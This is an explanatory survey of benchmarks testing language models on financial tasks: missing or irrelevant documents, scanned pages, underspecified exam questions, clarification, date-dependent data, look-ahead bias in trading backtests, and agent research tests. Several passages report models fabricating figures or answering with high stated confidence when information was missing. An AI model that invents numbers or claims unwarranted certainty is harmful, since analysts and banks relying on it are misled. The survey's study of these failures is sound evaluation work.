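With β = 1, this has the same form as F1. Kamble and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives more weight to grounding. These are the results for six of the 24 models, in percent:

| Model | Original request | Robustness | Grounding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98 | 90 | 59 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96 | 89 | 38 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 86 | 39 | 44 |
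| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 85 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 85 | 47 | 52 |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96 | 83 | 80 | 81 |

OpenAI's o3-mini is the most robust model in FailSafeQA, but it responded acceptably only 59% of the time when it didn't have the right document. According to the paper's abstract, it fabricated information in 41% of tested cases, but that figure covers only the cases without the right document. Palmyra-Fin is the best grounded model and has the highest combined score.

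Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which sells Palmyra-Fin, and the choice of β affects Palmyra-Fin's first place. With β = 1, the open model Qwen2.5-32B would score about the same, at 82% to Palmyra-Fin's 81%. Palmyra-Fin's lead over o3-mini is more secure and would reverse only if β were above about 2.2.

### Robust or grounded

The choice between o3-mini and Palmyra-Fin depends partly on how often requests come with an irrelevant document. On the original requests, o3-mini fails 2% of the time and Palmyra-Fin 4%. With an irrelevant document, o3-mini fails 33% of the time and Palmyra-Fin 5%. If all failures are equally serious, Palmyra-Fin is the better choice once more than about 7% of requests come with an irrelevant document. That threshold rises to 20% if robustness scores replace the original ones. Missing documents matter less to this choice because ordinary software can detect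 a failed upload before the model runs.

But a model doesn't have to trade robustness for grounding. Across all 24 models, the two have a weak positive correlation of about 0.4, mainly because several small models do badly on both. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek's reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is as robust as Qwen's own version, but its grounding is half as good.

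Writing requests are riskier than questions. When the document was missing or irrelevant, o3-mini responded acceptably to 63% of questions but only 27% of writing requests. Kamble and colleagues suggest first extracting the facts with a question, then writing the text.

Newer models showed the same weakness later in 2025. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested robustness by putting FailSafeQA's requests to eight models, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. The models' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 5.9 out of 6 when the document contained the answer, but from 3.1 to 4.5 when it didn't. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rating on the unanswerable requests, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had the lowest. These averages don't show how often the models failed, because an average of 3.5 could come from a mixture of 6s and 1s or from responses that all narrowly pass or narrowly fail.

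In another part of FinTrust, Hu and colleagues removed the relevant figures from 1,000 questions, much as FinIndices leaves out required reports. The eleven models still gave a number in 18% to 39% of cases, usually with a statement that it was certain.

### Scanned pages

FailSafeQA simulates scanning errors, which did little harm to the stronger models. GPT-4o scored 95% with or without them, while o3-mini lost eight points and the weakest models lost 17. A model can often repair a garbled word from the words around it, but a wrong digit is harder to repair because a debt limit of 3.5 times EBITDA misread as 8.5 still looks like a normal number. A scanner that reads 99.9% of characters correctly still gets three wrong on a 3,000-character page, and one of them could be that digit.

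*FinCriticalED* (2025) tests for this kind of error on 859 pages from real financial documents, in which experts marked 9,481 facts, including amounts, dates and currency units. It evaluates 13 systems and warns that a good score for reading text does not guarantee that a system reproduces these facts correctly.

Some models now read page images directly, which avoids a separate conversion to text. In *FinDocMRE* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy rose as image resolution increased from 60 to 110 dots per inch, then levelled off. *When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on French financial documents and found 85% to 90% accuracy on text and tables but 34% to 62% on charts.

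### Exam questions with a premise removed

*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) tests models on questions with missing information. It contains 1,178 practice questions, in English for the CFA exam and in Chinese for China's accountancy exam, and 842 altered versions, each with at least one premise removed. The premises of an original question together imply a single conclusion. The premises left in an altered version must still be consistent with each other but allow at least two different conclusions.

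The missing premise can be an economic assumption, a contract term, an accounting standard or a method of calculation. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts five years and is worth nothing at the end. Under straight-line depreciation, the first-year expense is $20,000. If the question omits "straight-line", it still reads well, but double-declining balance, another common method, gives $40,000.

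One question in RealFin asks what an auditor should do after discovering a material misstatement caused by fraud. The original version specifies the auditing standard, and the answer is to reassess the risk of fraud and reconsider the reliability of earlier evidence. The altered version omits the standard, so the auditor's duties are unclear. GPT-5.1-mini failed to identify the omission in both English and Chinese. In English, it assumed a standard and chose the same two steps, with 85% confidence. In Chinese, it chose all four steps offered, with 91% confidence.

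Dai and colleagues score the altered questions against the original answers, so the English response counts as correct even though the model guessed the standard. The prompt also requires an answer in capital letters, so the model has no direct way to answer "cannot be determined". In a third version of the test, they replace the original answer with "none of the above". The table shows the results in percent.

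| Model | English: original | English: altered | English: none of the above | Chinese: original | Chinese: altered | Chinese: none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.59 | 89.01 | 68.23 | 80.81 | 68.45 | 30.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.99 | 88.19 | 72.38 | 73.42 | 84.80 | 48.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.81 | 89.62 | 70.11 | 69.37 | 80.46 | 37.36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.42 | 88.83 | 59.94 | 76.32 | 92.00 | 44.85 |
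| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.55 | 86.34 | 56.87 | 81.06 | 80.00 | 36.21 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance drops consistently when conditions are missing, but all five models score higher on the altered English questions than on the originals. Removing a premise gives a model less to reason from, so the altered questions are probably easier in some other way. At least one of them, about which feature gives a partnership pass-through taxation, still has a definite answer, because pass-through taxation means by definition that only the partners pay tax.

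The "none of the above" version is more informative. GPT-5.1-mini failed to choose that option in 32% of the English questions and 69% of the Chinese ones. But a model can choose it without noticing that information is missing. For example, it could assume straight-line depreciation, calculate $20,000 and choose "none of the above" because that figure isn't among the options.

Dai and colleagues therefore also checked whether the explanations of eight open models identified the missing premise. Fin-R1 did best, identifying it in 42.5% of the English questions. GPT-OSS-120B identified it in 20.7%, although its average stated confidence was 95.7%. Dai and colleagues report "none of the above" scores of up to 89% for some reasoning models. For three of these models, the "none of the above" scores match the scores on the altered questions to two decimal places in both languages, which may be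 a reporting error.

### Asking for clarification

When a request leaves something out, an analyst can ask what the client meant. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill in language models with 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The model can search the filing and ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knows which answer is intended.

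Five models answered between 90% and 95% of questions correctly when told the intended reading. When they had to ask for it, the best of them got 28.9%. In a smaller test of newer models on 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 44.0%, but it had scored 46.0% without asking. Models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but then failed to use the reply to reach the right answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem outside finance, where two small models quickly learned through training when to ask, but answering after the clarification remained the main difficulty.

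FinInteract's low scores are partly due to its design. Wang and colleagues dropped any question that a model interpreted and answered as intended, without help, in at least two of ten attempts, so the intended reading of most remaining questions is hard to guess. People scored only 30% on a sample of 50. The Meta example is also odd, because FinInteract treats the segment figure as the obvious reading, but most analysts would assume the question was about the whole company. The scores therefore don't show how often models misread ordinary requests.

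*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models too. It posed questions about Indian mutual funds and supplied a real-looking figure that measured something else. One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, meaning money invested minus money withdrawn. The data contained only a field called "growth", with a value of 84,955. This was the month's change in assets in crore (tens of millions) of rupees, which also includes market gains. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, but the actual net inflow was 29,329 crore.

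Seven of the eight models gave wrong answers in 69% to 90% of such cases. The eighth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 30% and flagged the problem or asked a question in the rest. Newer models do not always do better, as Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 79%. The test has only 14 questions of this kind, all designed to mislead, so these percentages do not estimate error rates in everyday use.

When Yadav and colleagues supplied all the candidate figures with clear labels, three older models' wrong answers fell from 96 to 7 out of 126. Rewriting the questions to name the required field made almost no difference. A bank can label its own data, but its users may still leave some assumptions unstated.

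### Why ordinary scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks, like the CFA exam, give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention such as "cannot be determined", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Ambiguous questions make this worse if the reference answer follows the most common reading, because a model then gets full marks for silently assuming that reading and none for asking. In FinInteract, GPT-4o scored 12.1% without asking when graded against the intended reading, but would have scored 37.0% against the obvious one. General benchmarks have ambiguous questions too. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) classified between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used sets as underspecified, and models scored higher after the researchers rewrote them. So some general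 scores may understate what models can do with clear questions.

Scoring models by cost can reverse their ranking. Suppose a bank gives two models 100 questions about debt limits, and the documents needed for 20 of them are missing. Model A answers all 100. Model B abstains on 18 of the 20 unanswerable questions, but also on 12 that it could have answered. Each abstention costs $50 because an analyst has to do the work, and each wrong answer costs $250 to find and correct.

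| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 66 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 4 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 66% |
| Cost | $7,000 | $2,500 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but costs almost three times as much. It even costs more than having an analyst answer all 100 questions, which would cost $5,000. Model B is cheaper as long as a wrong answer costs more than $62.50, or 1.25 times as much as an abstention.

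The same costs determine when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of $250 × (1 − p), which is less than the $50 cost of abstaining only when p is above 80%. This rule works only if the model can estimate p accurately. GPT-OSS-120B's confidence averaged 95.7% on the RealFin questions, so an 80% cut-off would probably stop few of its guesses.

Telling a model to be careful can also make it ask too many questions. Yadav and colleagues instructed a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check what each data field measured before answering. With ambiguous data, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its questions rose from 1 to 33 and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. It still asked in 21 of 53 cases when clear labels made questions unnecessary. The researchers calculated that the instruction was the best policy only if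 an unnecessary question is between half as bad as a wrong answer and about equally bad. If it is less than half as bad, always asking is better.

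## Answers that depend on the date: market data and trading tests

A request can also be incomplete because it lacks a precise date. NVIDIA's revenue "in 2024" could mean the calendar year or the company's fiscal year 2024, which ended in January 2024 and fell almost entirely in 2023. Share prices move by the minute, companies restate past results, and statistical offices revise their figures. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) therefore splits the error in an inflation forecast into the difference between the forecast and the first published figure, and the later revision of that figure.

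### One question, two correct answers

A financial figure depends on both the period it describes and the date someone looks it up. Suppose the company in the loan question finds an accounting error. It restates its EBITDA from $400 million to $360 million for last year, and from $190 million to $170 million for the first half of that year. Net debt including leases is still $1,470 million.

| Figures used | EBITDA for the twelve months to June, $ million | Debt ratio |
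|---|---|---|
| Original | 220 + 400 − 190 = 430 | 3.4 |
| Restated | 220 + 360 − 170 = 410 | 3.6 |
| Original full year, restated half-year | 220 + 400 − 170 = 450 | 3.3 |

For the same question and period, the correct answer was 3.4 before the restatement and is 3.6 after it, so the company has gone from meeting its limit of 3.5 to breaching it. An answer of 3.3 was never correct, but a model could easily produce it by taking each figure from whichever filing its search returns first.

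Market feeds, which carry prices and volumes from exchanges and data companies, change much faster. A price taken during trading may differ from the closing price. Past prices can change too. After a two-for-one split, a $100 share becomes two $50 shares, and many feeds then halve all the earlier prices so that the split doesn't look like a crash on the chart. A date before the split then has two correct prices, the original and the adjusted one.

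### Fetching the current figure

*FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find financial figures. The benchmark, first released in 2025, has 635 questions written by financial experts. Of these, 244 ask for a current figure, such as IBM's latest closing price, and 219 ask for a single past figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020. The other 172 require investigation, such as finding the month with the S&P 500's largest rise since 2010. For the current figures, a script fetches the correct answer from a data service after the market closes.

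The researchers tested 21 models and products in August 2025. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The first three columns cover global markets.

| | Current figure | Past figure | Investigation | Current figure, Greater China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 73.3 | 51.4 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76.9 | 67.2 | 47.6 | 60.4 |
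| DouBao | 61.2 | 33.6 | 22.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 44.5 | 27.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without search | 0.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The best model matched the experts on global investigations, which take a person up to an hour, but trailed them on current prices, which take a minute or two. Without search, models scored at or near zero on current figures because no training data contains today's price. Even with search, they often returned outdated pages or confused opening and closing prices.

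Access to a proper data source helps models answer questions about current figures. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on these questions on its own website and 69.2% in Tencent's YuanBao app, which adds a financial data plugin. Its score on investigations stayed at 14%.

The marking is less certain for current figures than for the rest. The model judge agreed with people on about 92% of those answers and 95% or more of the others. Its instructions are also to check only the number and ignore the date, so an old price passes if the number matches.

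*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from autumn 2026, stores each question with a short program that calls a professional data service and returns the day's correct answer, so the wording never has to change. Six recent models with ordinary web search scored between 70.9% (Kimi K3) and 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 74.5%. The researchers dropped the types of question that every model got right in a trial run, and many of the remaining questions concern obscure securities, so these scores don't show a lack of progress since FinSearchComp.

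Between 14 and 16 September 2026, the correct answer changed for 76 of 109 questions. One Hong Kong stock's latest daily volume was 372,000 shares on the first day and 50,000 on the second. The answer stayed at 50,000 on the third day because the latest session on record was still 15 September. Copying the previous day's answers would have given the wrong answer to about 61% of questions, even allowing for rounding.

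The daily updates also show how consistently a model answers the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions (67%) correctly on 14 September and 57 again on 16 September, but it answered only 46 of the 85 (54%) correctly on both days.

In most of the errors Wang and colleagues found, the model had checked two or three pages but then took a figure with a slightly different definition. For the two-year Chinese government bond yield, some models reported 1.247% from a data aggregation website, while the official figure was 1.2439%. A user can catch this only if the model cites its source and date. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a set of 123 financial search tasks, 17.48% of attempts with a correct answer lacked a complete, verifiable chain of evidence.

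### How a model can appear to forecast

Using old data avoids the problem of changing answers but creates another when the task is prediction. To test whether a model can pick stocks, a tester might give it the prices and news available in March 2022, ask what to buy, and calculate the profit from what happened next. This is a backtest, and it is fair for an ordinary statistical model fitted only to earlier data. But a language model released in 2026 has been trained on text written up to perhaps late 2025, including articles about which shares rose in 2022 and why. The model can therefore recall the outcome, or be influenced by it, while appearing to reason from the March data. This is look-ahead bias, and the apparent skill disappears when the model has to predict events that nobody has written about yet.

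In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured recall directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it market data, how individual US stocks moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

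*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a companion study, examined 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. Given only the company's ticker symbol and the dates, the same model correctly predicted whether the stock would beat the market for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. After the same kind of correction for guessing as on the CFA exams, but with a 50% chance of guessing right, 59.2% corresponds to remembering about 18% of the outcomes. Remembering even a small share can be profitable. An agent based on Gemini earned 0.326% per announcement before its cutoff when it could see the company's name, and lost 0.255% per announcement after it.

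### Telling the model to forget

Researchers often try to prevent this by instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) tested whether models follow that instruction. One prompt sets the date as 15 May 2005 and gives the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). It forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for a forecast of the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt is identical except that it asks for a forecast for a date far in the future, after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts for both prompts, because the permitted information is the same.

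None of the models tested passed. In one example, Kimi K2 forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, citing the central bank's behavior in the 1990s. The actual rate that day was 5.0%. The explanation is sensible and the match could be chance, so telling whether the model remembered the rate requires comparing the two dates rather than reading a single answer.

Inflation forecasts have the same problem. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses models to study why forecasters missed the 2021 rise in inflation, but the models' training data included text about that rise. The study compares forecasts by simulated personas. This cancels out the leaked knowledge only if that knowledge affects every persona equally. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, mentions an earlier study in which models' inflation forecasts were much worse for dates outside the models' training window.

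Forecasts made before the event avoid the bias, and they give a more favourable picture. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US indicators, including inflation, every hour until the official release. Over six months the best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the overall score, though accuracy varied widely between indicators. The estimates covered a month or quarter that was under way or had just finished, and much of the evidence was already online, so they don't show that models can forecast inflation a year ahead.

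Another remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When they predicted stock returns from headlines, the models whose training covered the outcome period had a measurable advantage. Some predictive ability remained without that advantage, both in this test and in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which examined predictions of companies' investment spending. Models trained only on earlier text are much smaller than the leading ones, so *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound.

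The data in a backtest can leak future information even if the model doesn't. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar day, so a headline published at 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short (bets on a fall) after bad news. The rule earned 0.320% per trade when headlines and prices were matched by day, but lost 0.067% when it could trade only at the next opening price after publication.

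### Chinese shares with the names removed

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tried to remove the effect of memory from a long backtest. The team, from Tsinghua University, the AI company StepFun and other institutions, had ten models trade the 300 large Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 index from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each model started with one million yuan and could look up past prices, trading volumes and measures derived from them, but not news or filings. Orders were filled at the next day's opening price, and trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

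The models saw aliases such as "asset_0006" instead of company names, and day numbers instead of dates. The software translated every request to the data tools and masked every reply, so the real names never appeared. The models still saw the real returns and volatility.

Hiding the names clearly changed the models' explanations. With names visible, StepFun's model justified one purchase by calling Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", and another by citing a price jump on 18 October that was not in the data it had received. With names hidden, it cited only returns, volatility and rankings. When it received no market data, it still traded if it was given names, but kept its cash if it was given only aliases.

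To check the masking, the researchers had ten models try to identify the stock and date behind 200 masked samples. The highest success rate for identifying both, within generous limits, was 1.5%. One model included the right stock among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, about six times the 1.7% expected from picking five of 300 stocks at random, so the masking works well but not perfectly.

Masking also removes knowledge that an analyst may legitimately use, such as what a company sells. In separate two-month tests, hiding names and dates lowered the median returns of GPT-5.5, Doubao and Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. Those tests can't show how much of the drop came from losing remembered outcomes and how much from losing ordinary knowledge of the companies.

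### From 85.3% to less than nothing

Qwen3.6-Plus had a raw return of 85.3% in the main test, compared with 36.9% for the index, while Kimi K2.6 lost 24.2%. Five of the ten models beat the index, about as many as would be expected if each had an even chance of doing so.

A return above the index is not necessarily due to picking good companies. If volatile stocks do well for two years, anyone who holds many of them will do well too. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each day's return on a stock into three parts:

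return = common market return + Σ (exposure to a style × that style's return) + remainder

A style is a feature that stocks share, such as high volatility or a recent rise in price, and the study uses nine of them. Suppose a stock rises 5% on a day when the market's common return is 2% and the stock's volatility accounts for another 2%. The remaining 1% is specific to the company. A portfolio's selection alpha is the average of these remainders, weighted by the size of each holding. It is the part of the return that could reflect skill in choosing stocks.

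| Model | Total return, % | Market | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts don't add up to the total return, mainly because the total compounds over time while the parts are sums of daily contributions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and the other nine models had negative ones. Qwen's lead over the index came almost entirely from its styles.

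Much simpler software did as well. The researchers also ran 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on price data up to 2022, and 14 of them beat the index. The best gained 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

### Costs, luck and short samples

Some of the negative alphas may reflect trading costs rather than bad choices. Trades cost an average of 0.10% of the amount traded. Gemini traded about 101 times its portfolio's value each year, which cost roughly 10% a year, or 22 percentage points over the test. Qwen traded about 32 times its portfolio's value each year, which cost about seven points over the test. For several models, the attributed returns add up to roughly the return after costs, so selection alpha probably includes the costs. Without them, Qwen's and Claude's choices might look slightly good, while Gemini's and Kimi's would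 still look poor. But an investor has to pay these costs, and trading too often is also a mistake.

Luck is harder to remove. A common measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of cash divided by the volatility of returns, both per year. (The Chinese study leaves out the return on cash.) With T years of daily data, its 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96/√T. One year therefore gives an interval about 3.9 wide, which is also the median width Wang found across 26 leaderboard entries. A ratio of 0 means no reward for risk and a ratio of 1 means a good investment, but a year of trading can barely distinguish the two. Narrowing the interval to a width of 1 would take about 15 years of data.

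The same reasoning applies to Qwen's lead over the index. Its annual information ratio, which is the average lead divided by the volatility of that lead, was 0.48. Multiplying by the square root of the test's 2.2 years gives 0.7, well below the 2 or so that statisticians usually require to rule out chance. At that rate, the test would have to run for about 17 years to reach 2.

Trading results also vary between runs of the same model. Wang ran six models 91 times over three periods of the US market: 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Live trading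 contests avoid look-ahead bias but can't be rerun on the same trading days.

### Whether profit measures reliability

Even a perfectly measured trading profit would be a poor guide to reliability. A model could read every filing correctly and still earn no alpha, because other investors read the same filings and prices already reflect them. A careless model can make money in a rising market. The answer to the loan question can be checked against documents, but a sensible decision to buy a share can still lose money. The Chinese test didn't include filings, so its results don't show how well the models would have read them.

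Trading tests can measure reliability if they score behavior the model controls. In Wang's experiments, adding one rule to the prompt, to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, lowered the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The model followed the instruction each time, though it didn't pick better stocks. For a bank that wants its software to stay within a limit, following the instruction matters more.

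## Research by agents: Finance Agent and BigFinanceBench

Most of the tests discussed so far either give the model its documents or ask it to look up a single figure. Finance Agent and BigFinanceBench give it only a question and some tools. Like an analyst starting on the loan question, the model has to decide which filings to open, which figures and definitions to use, and how to combine them.

### How Finance Agent works

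Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes version 2 of the test, which has 927 questions about listed companies, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Vals AI keeps 450 of the questions private and bases scores on those.

The agent has six tools. One searches EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, and another searches the web. A third downloads and stores pages, and a fourth answers queries about them, so a long annual report doesn't have to fill the context window. The others are a calculator and a source of past share prices. An agent scores zero on any question that takes it more than two hours.

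One question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan. For 2020 the model divided medical costs of $86,264 million by premium revenue of $100,055 million and got 86.2%. For 2025 it got 91.9%. The answer, which passed every check, was that Centene owed nothing at company level in either year, but that the rule applies plan by plan and some plans did owe rebates.

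A small mistake in choosing the revenue figure would have changed that conclusion. Centene also reports combined premium and service revenue, which was $103,800 million in 2020. Dividing by this figure gives 83.1%, below the 85% minimum.

Each question has a rubric of weighted checks. An answer scores zero if it fails any check designated a dealbreaker. Otherwise it earns partial credit according to the weights of the checks it passes. Vals AI also reports an all-pass score. Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the answers, and each model's score is its average over three runs.

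Suppose the loan question had this rubric:

| Check | Weight | Dealbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio today is 3.4 | 5 | Yes |
| Ratio after the fall in profit is 3.8 | 5 | Yes |
| Twelve-month EBITDA is $430 million | 3 | No |
| Cites the definition of debt in the loan agreement | 2 | No |

A memo that gets all the numbers right but omits the citation earns 13 of 15 points (87%) under partial credit and zero under all-pass. A memo that omits the leases gives ratios of 3.0 and 3.3 and scores zero on both measures, even though its EBITDA is right. Without dealbreakers, the second memo would earn 20% under partial credit, even though the bank would receive the opposite of the correct conclusion.

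### Three changes of version

The best score rose from 46.8% in August 2025 to 69.47% in November 2026. Vals AI changed the test three times in between, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) presented the first version, with 537 questions and four tools. Just over half of the questions were easy by an analyst's standards, such as what Salesforce's revenue was in one quarter. An answer had to include every key point in the expert's answer and contradict none of it. For a question about Carvana's gross profit per car, the key points were the 2019 and 2024 amounts, the annual growth rate and two reasons for the increase.

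OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8% when each type of question counted equally, but when each question counted equally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it by 52.0% to 51.4%. Early results were especially poor on questions about trends within a company, where ten of the 22 models scored 0%, according to The Decoder.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) describes the first revision. Finance professionals rechecked the data, and many questions got fixed dates instead of phrases such as "current year". Vals AI also changed the search tool, the prompt and the judge. By May 2026 the best score was 64.37%, from Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the rise of almost 18 points since the first paper came from better models, and some may have come from the cleaner test, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

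For the later versions, models that took more than one of them give a better idea of what changed. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37 | 51.51 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.33 | 51.03 | |
| DeepSeek V4 | 60.39 | 44.08 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 65.40 | 67.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 58.59 | 67.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53.54 | 60.43 |
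| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 69.47 |

Version 2 was much harder. It replaced the simple lookup questions with ones that draw on several documents, tightened the rules on rounding, and called for answers to include points that a skilled analyst would add without being asked. The three older models scored 12 to 16 points lower, even though the main score now gives partial credit.

The best score therefore rose only from 64.37% in May 2026 to 65.40% in October, although the models improved a good deal. When both are tested on version 2, Gemini 4 Argon beats Claude Opus 4.7 by almost 14 points. The best all-pass score on version 2 is 55.79%.

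Version 2.1 had the opposite effect and raised scores. Claude Opus 5.5 gained nine points from the version change alone. Of the 38 highest-scoring models on version 2.1, 24 also have a score on version 2, and 23 of those scored higher on 2.1. The average gain across the 24 was 6.9 points, though this may be slightly inflated because the comparison leaves out models with low scores on 2.1. The best score rose by 4.1 points, more than the 1.8 points by which Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon on the same test.

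The scores alone don't show why version 2.1 was easier. Vals AI may have corrected reference answers, relaxed the marking, improved the tools or changed the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 33 minutes and nearly two million tokens per question on both versions, and it would probably have finished sooner if the questions had become much simpler. Corrected answers or more lenient marking therefore seem more likely for that model, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gained 12 points, used 75% more tokens than before.

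### From earnings reports to financial models

Scores on version 2 vary far more between types of task than between the leading models. The table gives the best score on each type, in percent. Five models achieved these nine scores.

| Type of task | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare a software company's quarterly results with its own forecasts | 84.8 |
| General qualitative | Compare how three retailers plan to use their cash | 83.4 |
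| General quantitative | Compare how long two retailers hold their inventory | 81.8 |
| Market analysis | Measure how a share price reacted to the sale of a business | 79.7 |
| Disclosure analysis | Track changes in Boeing's reporting over three years | 74.5 |
| Adjustments | Reconcile official operating income with management's version | 60.5 |
| Comparables | Rank large banks by capital above their required minimum | 52.0 |
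| Precedents | Rank recent takeovers by price relative to EBITDA | 49.8 |
| Financial modelling | Decide whether one fashion company could justify buying another | 34.5 |

In an earnings question, the company usually states both the forecast and the result, and the model has to find and compare them. Questions about comparables and precedents require figures that companies calculate differently. An oil company's EBITDA, for example, may or may not include exploration costs. The model has to put the companies' figures on the same basis, often using footnotes, and one wrong adjustment can change the ranking. Vals AI also deliberately leaves some industry conventions out of its questions, so the model has to know them.

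Financial modelling adds a long chain of calculations to these choices. A common method, discounted cash flow, values a company by estimating its future cash flows and reducing each one more the later it arrives. Suppose a company will produce $100 million next year, the discount rate is 9% and cash flow grows by 2% a year forever. The company is worth 100/(0.09 − 0.02), or about $1,429 million. With growth of 3%, it is worth about $1,667 million, or 17% more. If the final value is a dealbreaker, an answer whose growth assumption differs by one percentage point loses all the credit.

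Small numerical differences can lower a score just as much. On one such task, Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, using 27 of them to run calculations one operation at a time. Its results were close to the reference values but outside the permitted tolerance, so it failed most of the checks. A banker might accept some of those near misses in a rough valuation, so 34.5% may understate how useful the leading models are for producing a first draft.

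Other evidence suggests that financial modelling is hard for agents. MBABench 2.0, a benchmark published by Snorkel AI, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's Astra passed the most, with 16 (15.8%), and Claude Fable 5.1 passed eight.

### Marking the working as well as the answer

In *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) grade each step of an agent's work because an analyst's manager wants to know where a number came from. Their benchmark, released in June 2026, has 928 questions written by 52 finance professionals, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors. A second professional recalculated each answer. The rubrics contain 15,656 yes-or-no criteria worth 36,241 points, an average of about 17 criteria and 39 points per question.

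All seven researchers work or used to work at Rogo, a company that sells AI for financial research, and two are now at OpenAI. They included a question only if Rogo's agent and at least one other leading system had failed it, which partly explains the low scores.

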